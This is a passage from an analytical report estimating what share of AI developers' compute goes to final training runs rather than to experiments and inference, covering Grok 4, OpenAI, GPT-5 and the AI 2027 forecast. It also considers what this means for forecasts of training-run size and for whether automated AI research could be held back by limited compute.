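or 84 days, and use about 400 million chip-hours. In a separate estimate of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI uses only 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 51 days on the same chips. For both of its figures to be right, each chip must have averaged 57% of its 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. The first would be exceptionally high, so the combination makes sense only if xAI did much of the training in an 8-bit format. Epoch AI warns that both figures rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

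Reinforcement learning would make the run longer. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. During reinforcement learning, the model writes long answers one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, but they do much less arithmetic with them than in pretraining, which processes many tokens at once. Some chips also sit idle while waiting for answers, as with Olmo 3.

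If half of Grok 4's FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half ran at 35%, the two halves would take 146 and 42 days. The total of 188 days is longer than the roughly five months between the completion of the 200,000-chip cluster and Grok 4's release. Raising utilisation during reinforcement learning to 20% cuts the total to 115 days, which fits. So either xAI kept its chips fairly busy during reinforcement learning, or that stage took well under half of the FLOP, or xAI saved time by reusing pretraining it had already done for Grok 3.

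Epoch AI estimates that xAI's fleet grew from about 203,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 615,000 a year later. If it grew at a steady rate, it provided about 3.3 billion chip-hours in 2025. Training Grok 4 would have used 8% of that total if it took 246 million chip-hours, or 12% if it took 400 million.

SpaceX's accounts make it possible to compare Grok 4 with development spending too. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists research and development costs of $5.06 billion in 2025 for its AI business, which includes the social network X, up from $1.18 billion in 2024. It breaks the increase down as follows:

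| Reason for the increase in research and development costs | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of AI chips | $1,673 million |
| Infrastructure and cloud computing | $1,440 million |
| Pay and allocated overheads | $775 million |
| Total | $3,888 million |

The first two rows add up to $3.1 billion and exclude the costs already present in 2024, so xAI spent at least that much on development compute in 2025. Pay and overheads were at least $0.8 billion, which leaves at most $4.3 billion for compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, whether it prices the chips at market rents or adds up their depreciation and electricity. That is 11% to 16% of xAI's spending on development compute. If the run took 400 million chip-hours, it cost about $800 million, or 19% to 26%.

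These shares cover only Grok 4, so the figure for all of xAI's final runs in 2025 must be higher. Some of the work may have taken place in 2024, which would lower that figure. Even so, xAI's share looks similar to those of OpenAI and the two Chinese developers, and this evidence comes from a different kind of company that mostly owns its chips.

The same filing reports that SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Grok 4's $490 million is only 4% of the 2025 amount, but capital spending is the wrong thing to divide by, because the chips it buys will be in use for years and the run needed them for a few months.

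Research costs kept rising in early 2026, reaching $2.38 billion in the first quarter, compared with $908 million a year earlier. Chip depreciation accounted for $908 million of the increase. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its next model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus II, and agreed to rent capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites remained for SpaceX's own models, so dividing Grok 5's training compute by the sites' full capacity would give too low a share.

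SpaceX's rental contracts also suggest that about $2 an hour, which seems reasonable for 2025, is too low for 2026. From October 2026 Google was to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s. That is around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Most companies still have older and cheaper contracts, but converting their 2026 spending at $2 an hour probably overstates how much new capacity they bought.

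### Training at night

A count of chips can't show how they are used, and at some sites their use changes during the day. Most of the chips at Project Rainier ran inference when Albergotti described it in October 2025. Anthropic used some of them for training runs in the evenings and paused those runs during the day when customers needed more computing power.

Sharing chips like this makes economic sense, because customers' demand has a daily peak and chips cost nearly as much idle as busy, but it makes the share harder to measure. Suppose a third of a company's chips train a model for ten hours each night. The run has 33% of the fleet at midnight and none at noon, and takes 14% of the day's chip-hours. A run that would need 60 days without interruption takes 144 nights, plus the time lost saving and reloading the model. Multiplying the number of chips by 144 full days would overestimate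 the run's computing by a factor of 2.4.

Power readings or thermal images wouldn't show how many hours went to training, since a busy chip gives off heat whether or not it is training. Only the company's own job records would. Albergotti doesn't say whether the evening runs were final runs. Experiments and reinforcement learning would suit an evening schedule better than full-size pretraining, which needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks.

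### The companies and the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover the five developers with the most computing power. The last column uses a world total of 16 million working H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world's working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
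| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers had 38% of the total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and other uses such as recommendation systems and biology. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the world had only 12 million working H100-equivalents and the five developers' share was closer to half, though the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall.

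A single training run uses a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to 16 million. If it grew at a steady rate, about 85 billion chip-hours were available over the year. Training Grok 4 used between 0.3% and 0.5% of that total.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies use the same kinds of chips for many other things. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to other companies, Anthropic among them, but also the chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half includes DeepMind's research along with search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the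 cloud half and 57% of the rest, so its part of the whole is

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

with a range of 32% to 67%. Google has published only the division into halves. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central guess once Gemini's customers are added.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and its recommendation systems for posts and advertisements probably used around half of those in operation. The company trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s. That is about 6% of the chips Epoch AI estimates Meta had running at the end of 2024, 13% of those available to its AI researchers, and 32% of the 100,000-chip cluster it had built for training such models. Meta never released Behemoth, so it adds nothing to the final-run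 share.

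## Why a company would keep its largest run small

In a simple economic model with the most basic assumptions, a sensible company would spend half or more of its development compute on the final training run, well above the 10% to 23% estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. More realistic assumptions bring the model's result much closer to those estimates.

### Experiments or a bigger run

A company can improve its next model by making the training run bigger or by first running experiments to find better methods. If methods become twice as efficient, a run achieves what used to take twice the compute. The company should divide its compute so that one more chip-hour would improve the model as much if spent on experiments as if spent on the training run.

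Let T be the compute in the final run and E the compute in experiments. Suppose that 1% more experiment compute makes the methods e% more efficient. One extra chip-hour then improves the result by a fraction 1/T if it goes into the run, and by e/E if it goes into experiments. The two are equal when E is e times T, so the best final-run share is

1 ÷ (1 + e).

If a company has 100 million chip-hours and e = 1, meaning that doubling the experiments doubles the efficiency of the methods, the result is proportional to E × T. With 90 million chip-hours for experiments and 10 million for the run, the product is 900. Moving one million chip-hours to the run makes it 10% bigger and lowers efficiency by only 1.1%, so the company should keep moving chip-hours until the split is even, where the product is 2,500. A final-run share of 10% is best only if e is 9.

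*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could speed up AI research, and its assumptions give a rough estimate of e. It assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that research effort, meaning staff and computing together, also triples. Dividing the two growth rates gives a return of about 1, so in the long run 1% more effort makes methods about 1% more efficient.

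Experiment compute is only part of that effort. If a company minimises its costs, the effect of each input is proportional to its share of spending. The earlier estimates for 2024 put compute at about 62% of OpenAI's research costs outside final runs, which gives an e of 0.62. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that experiment compute alone drives progress, which would make e equal to 1.

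The tripling covers only pretraining methods. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that training methods as a whole improve tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1. The last column of the table allows for growth, on the assumption that a company training one model is already running the experiments for a successor three times as large, as in the BLOOM example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What drives progress | e | Best share, no growth | Best share, next run three times as large |
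|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Staff and experiments | 0.62 | 62% | 35% |
| 3 times | Experiments alone | 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 times | Staff and experiments | 1.3 | 43% | 20% |
| 10 times | Experiments alone | 2.1 | 32% | 14% |

Experiments can therefore explain shares between 10% and 25%, but only for a company that is growing fast and gets high returns from research. The table leaves out two factors that affect the best share. A company gets some of its better methods free from other developers, so its own experiments are worth less than these industry-wide rates suggest, which raises the best share. Better methods can also make a model cheaper to serve, while a bigger run often produces a bigger model that costs more to serve, and this lowers the best share.

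In an interview quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, guessed that ten times as much compute might make the Gemini programme five times faster. At that rate, 1% more compute would speed up research by about 0.7%. If methods triple in efficiency in a year at the current speed, e would be about 0.8 for that year's gains, in the lower half of the table's range. Douglas also said that teams have to keep training big models to learn things that they can't learn from smaller ones. A final run is therefore partly an experiment for the next model, which is another reason not to make it too small.

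Experiments take a lot of computing power partly because small ones can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. A team that tested such a change only on a tiny model would underestimate its benefit. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that while some innovations take large training runs to develop, others need very little computing power.

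In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate how many useful experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute of its largest run, then multiplying by how far it can extrapolate from small tests. If experiments a thousandth the size of the full run are informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute of one full run. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on development outside its final runs in 2024 would have paid for around 1,150 experiments, each costing 1% as much as GPT-4.5. If useful tests have to grow along with the final run, a company that doubles the run must also double its research compute to test the same number of ideas. That would keep the largest run's share of compute steady as companies grow, but it doesn't explain why the share is low to begin with.

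### Training or inference

Companies also have to divide their computing power between training models and serving customers. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that they should devote comparable amounts to each.

Erdil's argument starts from the fact that a company can often get the same performance with more training and less inference, or the other way round. For example, it can train a smaller model on more data than usual. Training then takes more compute to reach the same performance, but each answer takes less because the model is smaller. As a rule of thumb, he assumes that a company can cut its inference compute to a tenth by using ten times as much training compute.

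Suppose a company spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. Under this rule it could spend 10 on each and serve its users equally well, for a total of 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if multiplying training by 10 divides inference by 10ᵃ, the cheapest split gives training a fraction

a ÷ (1 + a)

of the total. With a = 1 that is half, and with a = 2 it is two-thirds. One category would be ten times the other only if a were below 0.1 or above 10, and Erdil sees no evidence for values that extreme.

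The argument assumes that the company can predict demand and can still trade off training compute against inference compute. A company that has already made its model as small as it can may have no way left to reduce inference compute. In the survey Erdil uses, most techniques allow this trade over a range of about a factor of ten in training compute, although one covers a factor of a thousand.

The earlier estimates allow a rough test. For every dollar of inference, OpenAI spent about $0.27 on final runs in 2024, MiniMax spent $0.88 and Z.ai spent about $2.50. All three ratios are within a factor of ten of equal spending. OpenAI's split would be the cheapest if ten times as much training cut inference by a factor of only 1.9. OpenAI's ratio would be even lower if it included the inference that Microsoft paid for to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this inference was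 significant, but possibly less than OpenAI's own.

Passing this test doesn't mean much because the range is wide. OpenAI's inference spending was 36% of its development compute, so final runs that used anywhere from 4% to 100% of development compute would have passed. Erdil's rule also has no separate category for experiments. If all development counts as training, OpenAI spent $2.80 on training for every dollar of inference, which also passes. The rule is more useful for explaining why a company with few customers shouldn't train an enormous model. Z.ai's $2.50 could still make sense if the company expected many more customers later.

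### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, shift computing power towards inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* lists this technique, along with generating several answers and picking the best, among the methods that reduce training compute but increase inference compute. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more capable one, uses more training compute to reduce inference compute.

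Training a model to reason well was also unusually cheap at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have given the same overall performance. The tenfold saving is rough and depends on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, spending the extra compute used to train o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on more pretraining of GPT-4o would have made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores.

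Advances like this can sharply reduce the final run's share of compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But the effect should be temporary, because once post-training makes up a large part of the run, tripling post-training takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5.

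Erdil's logic still applies to reasoning models, but the cheapest split between training and inference has changed. If each answer takes far more inference, training that shortens answers or makes each word cheaper is worth more. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, stresses that a company pays for training once but for inference at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

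In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. During such a shortage, a company that can sell every chip-hour gives up revenue when it trains a bigger model. But if the training also reduces the computing power needed to run the model, the company can serve more customers with the same chips, so it isn't obvious that a shortage should lead to smaller runs.

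### Why long runs lose

A company could also make a run bigger by training for longer, but a competitor that starts later gets better chips and methods and can overtake the company.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out the best length for a run that has to finish by a fixed date. Let chips and methods together improve at a rate g per year. A run that starts later works more efficiently by a factor that grows exponentially with the delay, but it has less time. The product of efficiency and time is greatest when the run lasts

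1 ÷ g years.

With hardware progress alone, g was about 0.28 and the best length was about three and a half years. Epoch AI has since updated the calculation with methods that become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware that gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4,

and the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This is where the limit of about nine months comes from. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a company keeps adding newer chips during the run but can't change its methods. Using their original growth rates, the best length in that case is 10.2 months.

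A run can go a few months past the limit with little loss. With g at 1.4, six-month and twelve-month runs each achieve about 94% of what the best run could by the same deadline, but a two-year run achieves 46%.

Training runs are getting closer to the 8.6-month limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs reached the limit, companies would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

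But developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examines 95 past runs and finds that their chips were on average two and a half years out of date. If companies were trading time against better chips, longer runs should have used worse hardware than shorter ones, but they didn't. The longest run took six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit but also with many other theories. Epoch AI responds that the argument still gives a good upper bound, and that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

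Epoch AI believes OpenAI could have applied its new post-training methods to a larger model than GPT-5, but that this would have taken more time and experiment compute than OpenAI had. Time was short because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

Limiting how long a run lasts keeps its share of the year's compute down only if the number of chips it uses is also limited. GPT-4.5 used roughly 31% of OpenAI's fleet for about four months, or about 10% of the year's chip-hours. The whole fleet could have supplied those chip-hours in five or six weeks. Companies that rent chips have a reason to wait and then train quickly on a very large cluster, to the extent that the work can be divided among that many chips. A company can also start a new run as soon as the last one ends. Time pressure can explain why no single run gets very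 large, but not why all the final runs together take such a small share.

### Leaders and followers

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. Denain and Wu write that this knowledge spreads in ways such as publications, rumours and studying how a rival's model behaves. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months.

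Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, which is usually called distillation too. This doesn't take much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which might contain 100 billion tokens or more. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed for a model that is good at a broad range of tasks several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Very small distilled models perform much worse than the original. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 34% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself.

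Copying a leader's methods can raise a follower's final-run share, while distilling can lower it. Suppose a leader uses 10 units of compute for its final run and 90 for experiments, a share of 10%. A follower that copies the leader's methods and needs only half the compute for experiments has a share of 10 ÷ 55, or 18%. If it also distils, and so needs only a third of the compute for its final run, its share drops to 7%. A low share therefore doesn't prove that a follower does its own research.

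MiniMax's share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments and Z.ai's doesn't, but three numbers this uncertain aren't enough to tell whether the idea is right. If each could be off by a factor of two either way, the ratio between any two could be off by a factor of about 2.7, and even MiniMax's share is only 2.4 times OpenAI's. The companies also differ in size, products and accounting period, and any of these could affect their shares more than their distance from the frontier does.

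The three estimates do support the more modest conclusion that being behind has not spared the two Chinese companies most of the cost of development. Epoch AI argues from the same figures that copying can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. Copied methods still have to work on the follower's own data and chips, and a new training run can take another three months, during which the leaders move further ahead.

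### Other explanations for a low share

The economic arguments depend on the assumption that compute outside final runs produces useful information. Some of it may be waste, such as idle chips and failed jobs. If half of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other development in 2024 was wasted, final runs would still be only about 18% of the remaining spending. Waste also can't explain Olmo 3's share of 18%, because the Allen Institute for AI counted the chip-hours its runs used, not the hours chips were available.

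Unreleased models could make up another part. One more model that took as much compute as GPT-4.5 would have raised the share of OpenAI's development compute that went to large runs from about 10% to 17%. Raising the share to half would have taken five such models, which together would have used nearly half of OpenAI's estimated chip-hours for the year. One or two are plausible, and companies do sometimes train a very large model without releasing it, as Meta did with Behemoth.

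Another problem is that the "training" category in company accounts can include more than final runs. Whitfill and Wu use a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. If "training" there meant only final runs, their share would be 75%. But the training figure was $3 billion, more than twice the highest cost estimate for GPT-4.5, which made up most of the cost of OpenAI's final runs. The figure must therefore include a lot of other work. Whitfill and Wu apply the same ratio to four companies over a decade, and they call it their coarsest variable.

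Development compute may also include a growing amount of work that is neither an experiment nor a final run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in a passage Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been above 1% at the start, so it hardly affects the estimate for 2024, but by mid-2026 it could have been substantial. If coding agents took a fifth of development compute and the company divided the rest between experiments and final runs as before, a final-run share of 10% would fall to 8%.

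## What the shares mean for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from estimates of how large future training runs will be. A company can make its runs larger by adding computing power or by giving them a bigger share of what it already has. It can keep adding computing power as long as it can pay for the chips, but that share can't exceed 100%.

### Growth that happens only once

The size of a run is the product of five quantities:

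training FLOP = chips held × share assigned to the run × duration × peak speed × utilisation.

The share here is the fraction of the company's chips that work on the run while it lasts. On the earlier estimates for GPT-4.5, OpenAI had about 206,000 H100-equivalents and used 31% of them for 122 days, or roughly 10.5 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, that gives

206,000 × 0.31 × 1.05 × 10⁷ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

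Because the quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Suppose a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, and one year it also raises its largest run's share from 10% to 50%. That year's run is 4 × 5 = 20 times as large as the previous one. The next year's run, still at 50%, is only four times as large again. The higher share was worth

ln 5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months of growth in total compute. The company can't repeat this gain. Going from 50% to 100% would add only a factor of two, worth six months, and would leave nothing for customers or experiments. A forecaster who saw the 20-fold jump and extrapolated it for two more years would overestimate the size of the run 25-fold.

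When the share falls, the largest run grows more slowly than total compute. If total compute quadruples while the share drops to a quarter of what it was, the largest run stays the same size.

Even a 50% share would be hard for a single run to reach if the share is measured in chip-hours over a year. GPT-4.5's training run used about 10% of OpenAI's chip-hours for 2024. To use half, a company would have to keep two-thirds of its chips on one run for nine months, which is about the longest run that makes economic sense.

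Utilisation and a company's portion of the world's chips also have upper limits. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's portion rose during 2025, so part of its growth came from taking more of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

A one-off gain in training compute can still matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. At that rate, a fivefold gain would add about 10 points (6.5 × ln 5). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The 6.5-point estimate comes from comparing different models, so it may include some of the effect of better methods.

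### GPT-5 and the 10²⁷ FLOP run

A forecast that assumed a constant share would have been badly wrong about GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI's total chip-hours roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, according to the estimates from its power capacity. If GPT-5 was OpenAI's largest run of 2025, the largest run's share of the year's chip-hours fell by more than three-quarters. The share fell less if OpenAI trained a larger model that it didn't release, which is possible.

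Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods that needed relatively little compute. Until about September 2024, most language models had used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so tripling the post-training compute added little to the total. With the new methods, it helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have lacked the post-training data, time and experiment compute to scale up post-training further.

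How soon the saving disappears depends on how fast post-training compute grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase it tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to Epoch AI's illustrative starting costs of $20 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training.

| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
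| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million |
| 12 | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion |

After eight months, the run costs more than $202 million, the figure Epoch AI uses for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought that post-training couldn't keep growing this fast for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than even GPT-4.5.

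OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, or about half the total, for three months. He calls this "pretty irresponsible". The article also cites an estimate that serving models took 44% of OpenAI's compute, so with half the chips on one run, only 6% would have been left for all other research.

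The estimate of half the fleet may be too low. To finish 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, 250,000 H100s would have to average 51% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is very high, or 26% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is realistic. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the run would need about 320,000 chips, or 64% of the fleet. By the end of 2025, though, OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the same run would have used 18% of them.

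The share that a company can give to one run also depends on where its chips are. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it across several. Transformer describes training across several clusters as less efficient. The lower utilisation cancels part of the gain from using more chips.

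Growth in total compute also limits how often a company can make a 100-fold jump in training compute. A jump every two years would require total compute to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. A jump every three years would require almost fivefold growth a year, which he thinks might be feasible. If total compute grew fourfold a year and the largest run's share stayed constant, a jump would take about three years and four months.

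### What is known about later runs

Public evidence about runs since GPT-5 is thin. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that data on training compute since 2024 was scarce and asked companies to publish more. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Transformer reported suggestions that xAI had already completed one, but called them dubious because other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶, is between those values.

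The only compute figures for closed models released in 2026 seem to be guesses, such as Greenblatt's figure of around 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. Todd notes that Mythos costs customers about five times as much as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Training it would then have taken about five times the compute with the same amount of text, or 25 times with five times as much text. But price is weak evidence of size, especially when customers want more computing power than a company can supply.

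METR's finding about the growth of Anthropic's training compute doesn't help here, because the public report doesn't give the size of the runs. OpenAI published documentation for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI had predicted that its final run would be larger than GPT-4.5's, but no public estimate appears to settle whether it was.

### The shares assumed in AI 2027

Forecasters usually estimate future runs by combining several inputs. Epoch AI uses six to predict how many notable models will exceed various amounts of training compute. Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, is unusually explicit about how a leading company would divide its compute:

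| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast". He expects the company's total compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock of chips growing 2.25-fold and the company's portion of it growing 1.5-fold.

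Dean's 40% for 2024 looks high. To support it, Dean describes a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which together take 650,000 chip-months. Dean estimates that OpenAI's fleet averaged 250,000 H100s, which provides 3 million chip-months a year, so the two runs would use only 22% of it. The estimates in earlier sections put all of OpenAI's final runs at 7% of its compute spending in 2024, or about 12% of its chip-hours. Large runs that OpenAI never released could explain some of the difference, because Dean counts those as training too.

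So far, Dean's predictions about chips have been more accurate than his predictions about training runs. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's year-end estimates imply an average of about 900,000 for OpenAI. But he also expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, and Grok 4, which had the largest known run, came out in July 2025 and used half that much. He expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, and the guess for Mythos is a quarter of that. If these figures are roughly right, he mainly misjudged how much of their compute companies would give to one run, and for how long.

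Such a mistake changes the predicted date of a run more than the predicted growth rate. With total compute growing 3.4-fold a year, a run that is half the predicted size is about seven months behind schedule, and one that is a quarter of the size is about 14 months behind. As long as the share stays constant, runs still grow 3.4-fold a year.

A lower share than expected also leaves the company more room for a sudden increase in training compute. In discussing GPT-5, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI kept adding chips while its runs stopped growing, so its training compute could later rise much faster than its chip supply. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of the share should therefore expect later dates on average, but also give more weight to the possibility of one large jump.

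Dean's assumptions about experiments differ even more from the evidence. He expects experiments to grow from 4% of the company's compute to 35%, which would multiply experiment compute almost ninefold even if the company added no chips. But Denain and Wu's 10% figure for OpenAI implies that about two-thirds of its compute spending in 2024 already went to development outside final runs. In Dean's forecast, the combined share of synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers is only 25% in 2024 and reaches 63% at the end of 2027. If OpenAI was already close to 63% in 2024, most of the shift towards research that Dean expected had happened before his forecast began. The size of the remaining shift depends on how much of the two-thirds went to large unreleased runs.

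### Will experiments hold back AI researchers?

Once AI can do the work of human researchers, a company could have far more researchers than it has today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the AI systems cost about as much to run as today's. Its authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The number of chips available to test the researchers' ideas would not grow in the same way, so progress might speed up much less than the number of researchers suggests.

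How much less depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. The next table shows how total research effort changes when a company gets many more researchers but no more chips for experiments, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

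| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times the effort |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58. In a second version, research depends on how many experiments near the size of a full training run a company can afford. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew quickly, and the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

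If the elasticity is above 1, AI systems doing research could plausibly cause runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, they could do so only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause runaway progress too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just under the dividing line. The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that they set research compute at one-third of training compute throughout. Holding training compute fixed therefore holds research compute fixed too, and the regression can pick up only changes in the number of staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly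 wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

The ratio of development compute outside the final runs to compute for the final runs can change a lot. At the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from about two-thirds for the early OLMo models to more than four for Olmo 3. No comparable series exists for any of the four companies. A change in the ratio would matter much more than whether its true value in 2024 was one-third or nine, because a constant ratio doesn't affect either estimate.

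The argument for a bottleneck depends on improvements whose value is apparent only in large models. If useful tests must therefore use, say, 1% as much compute as the final run, better methods don't allow more tests per final run, because they reduce the compute needed for both by the same proportion. A company that gives the final run 10% of its development compute has enough left for 900 such tests. Taking the one-off fivefold gain in run size would raise that share to 50% and leave enough for only 100.

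The opposing view is that researchers can learn enough from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve those predictions. Whitfill and Wu add that extra researchers could design experiments more carefully and choose better ones to run. If a test of a fixed size remains informative, it will need a shrinking share of a company's computing power as the total grows.

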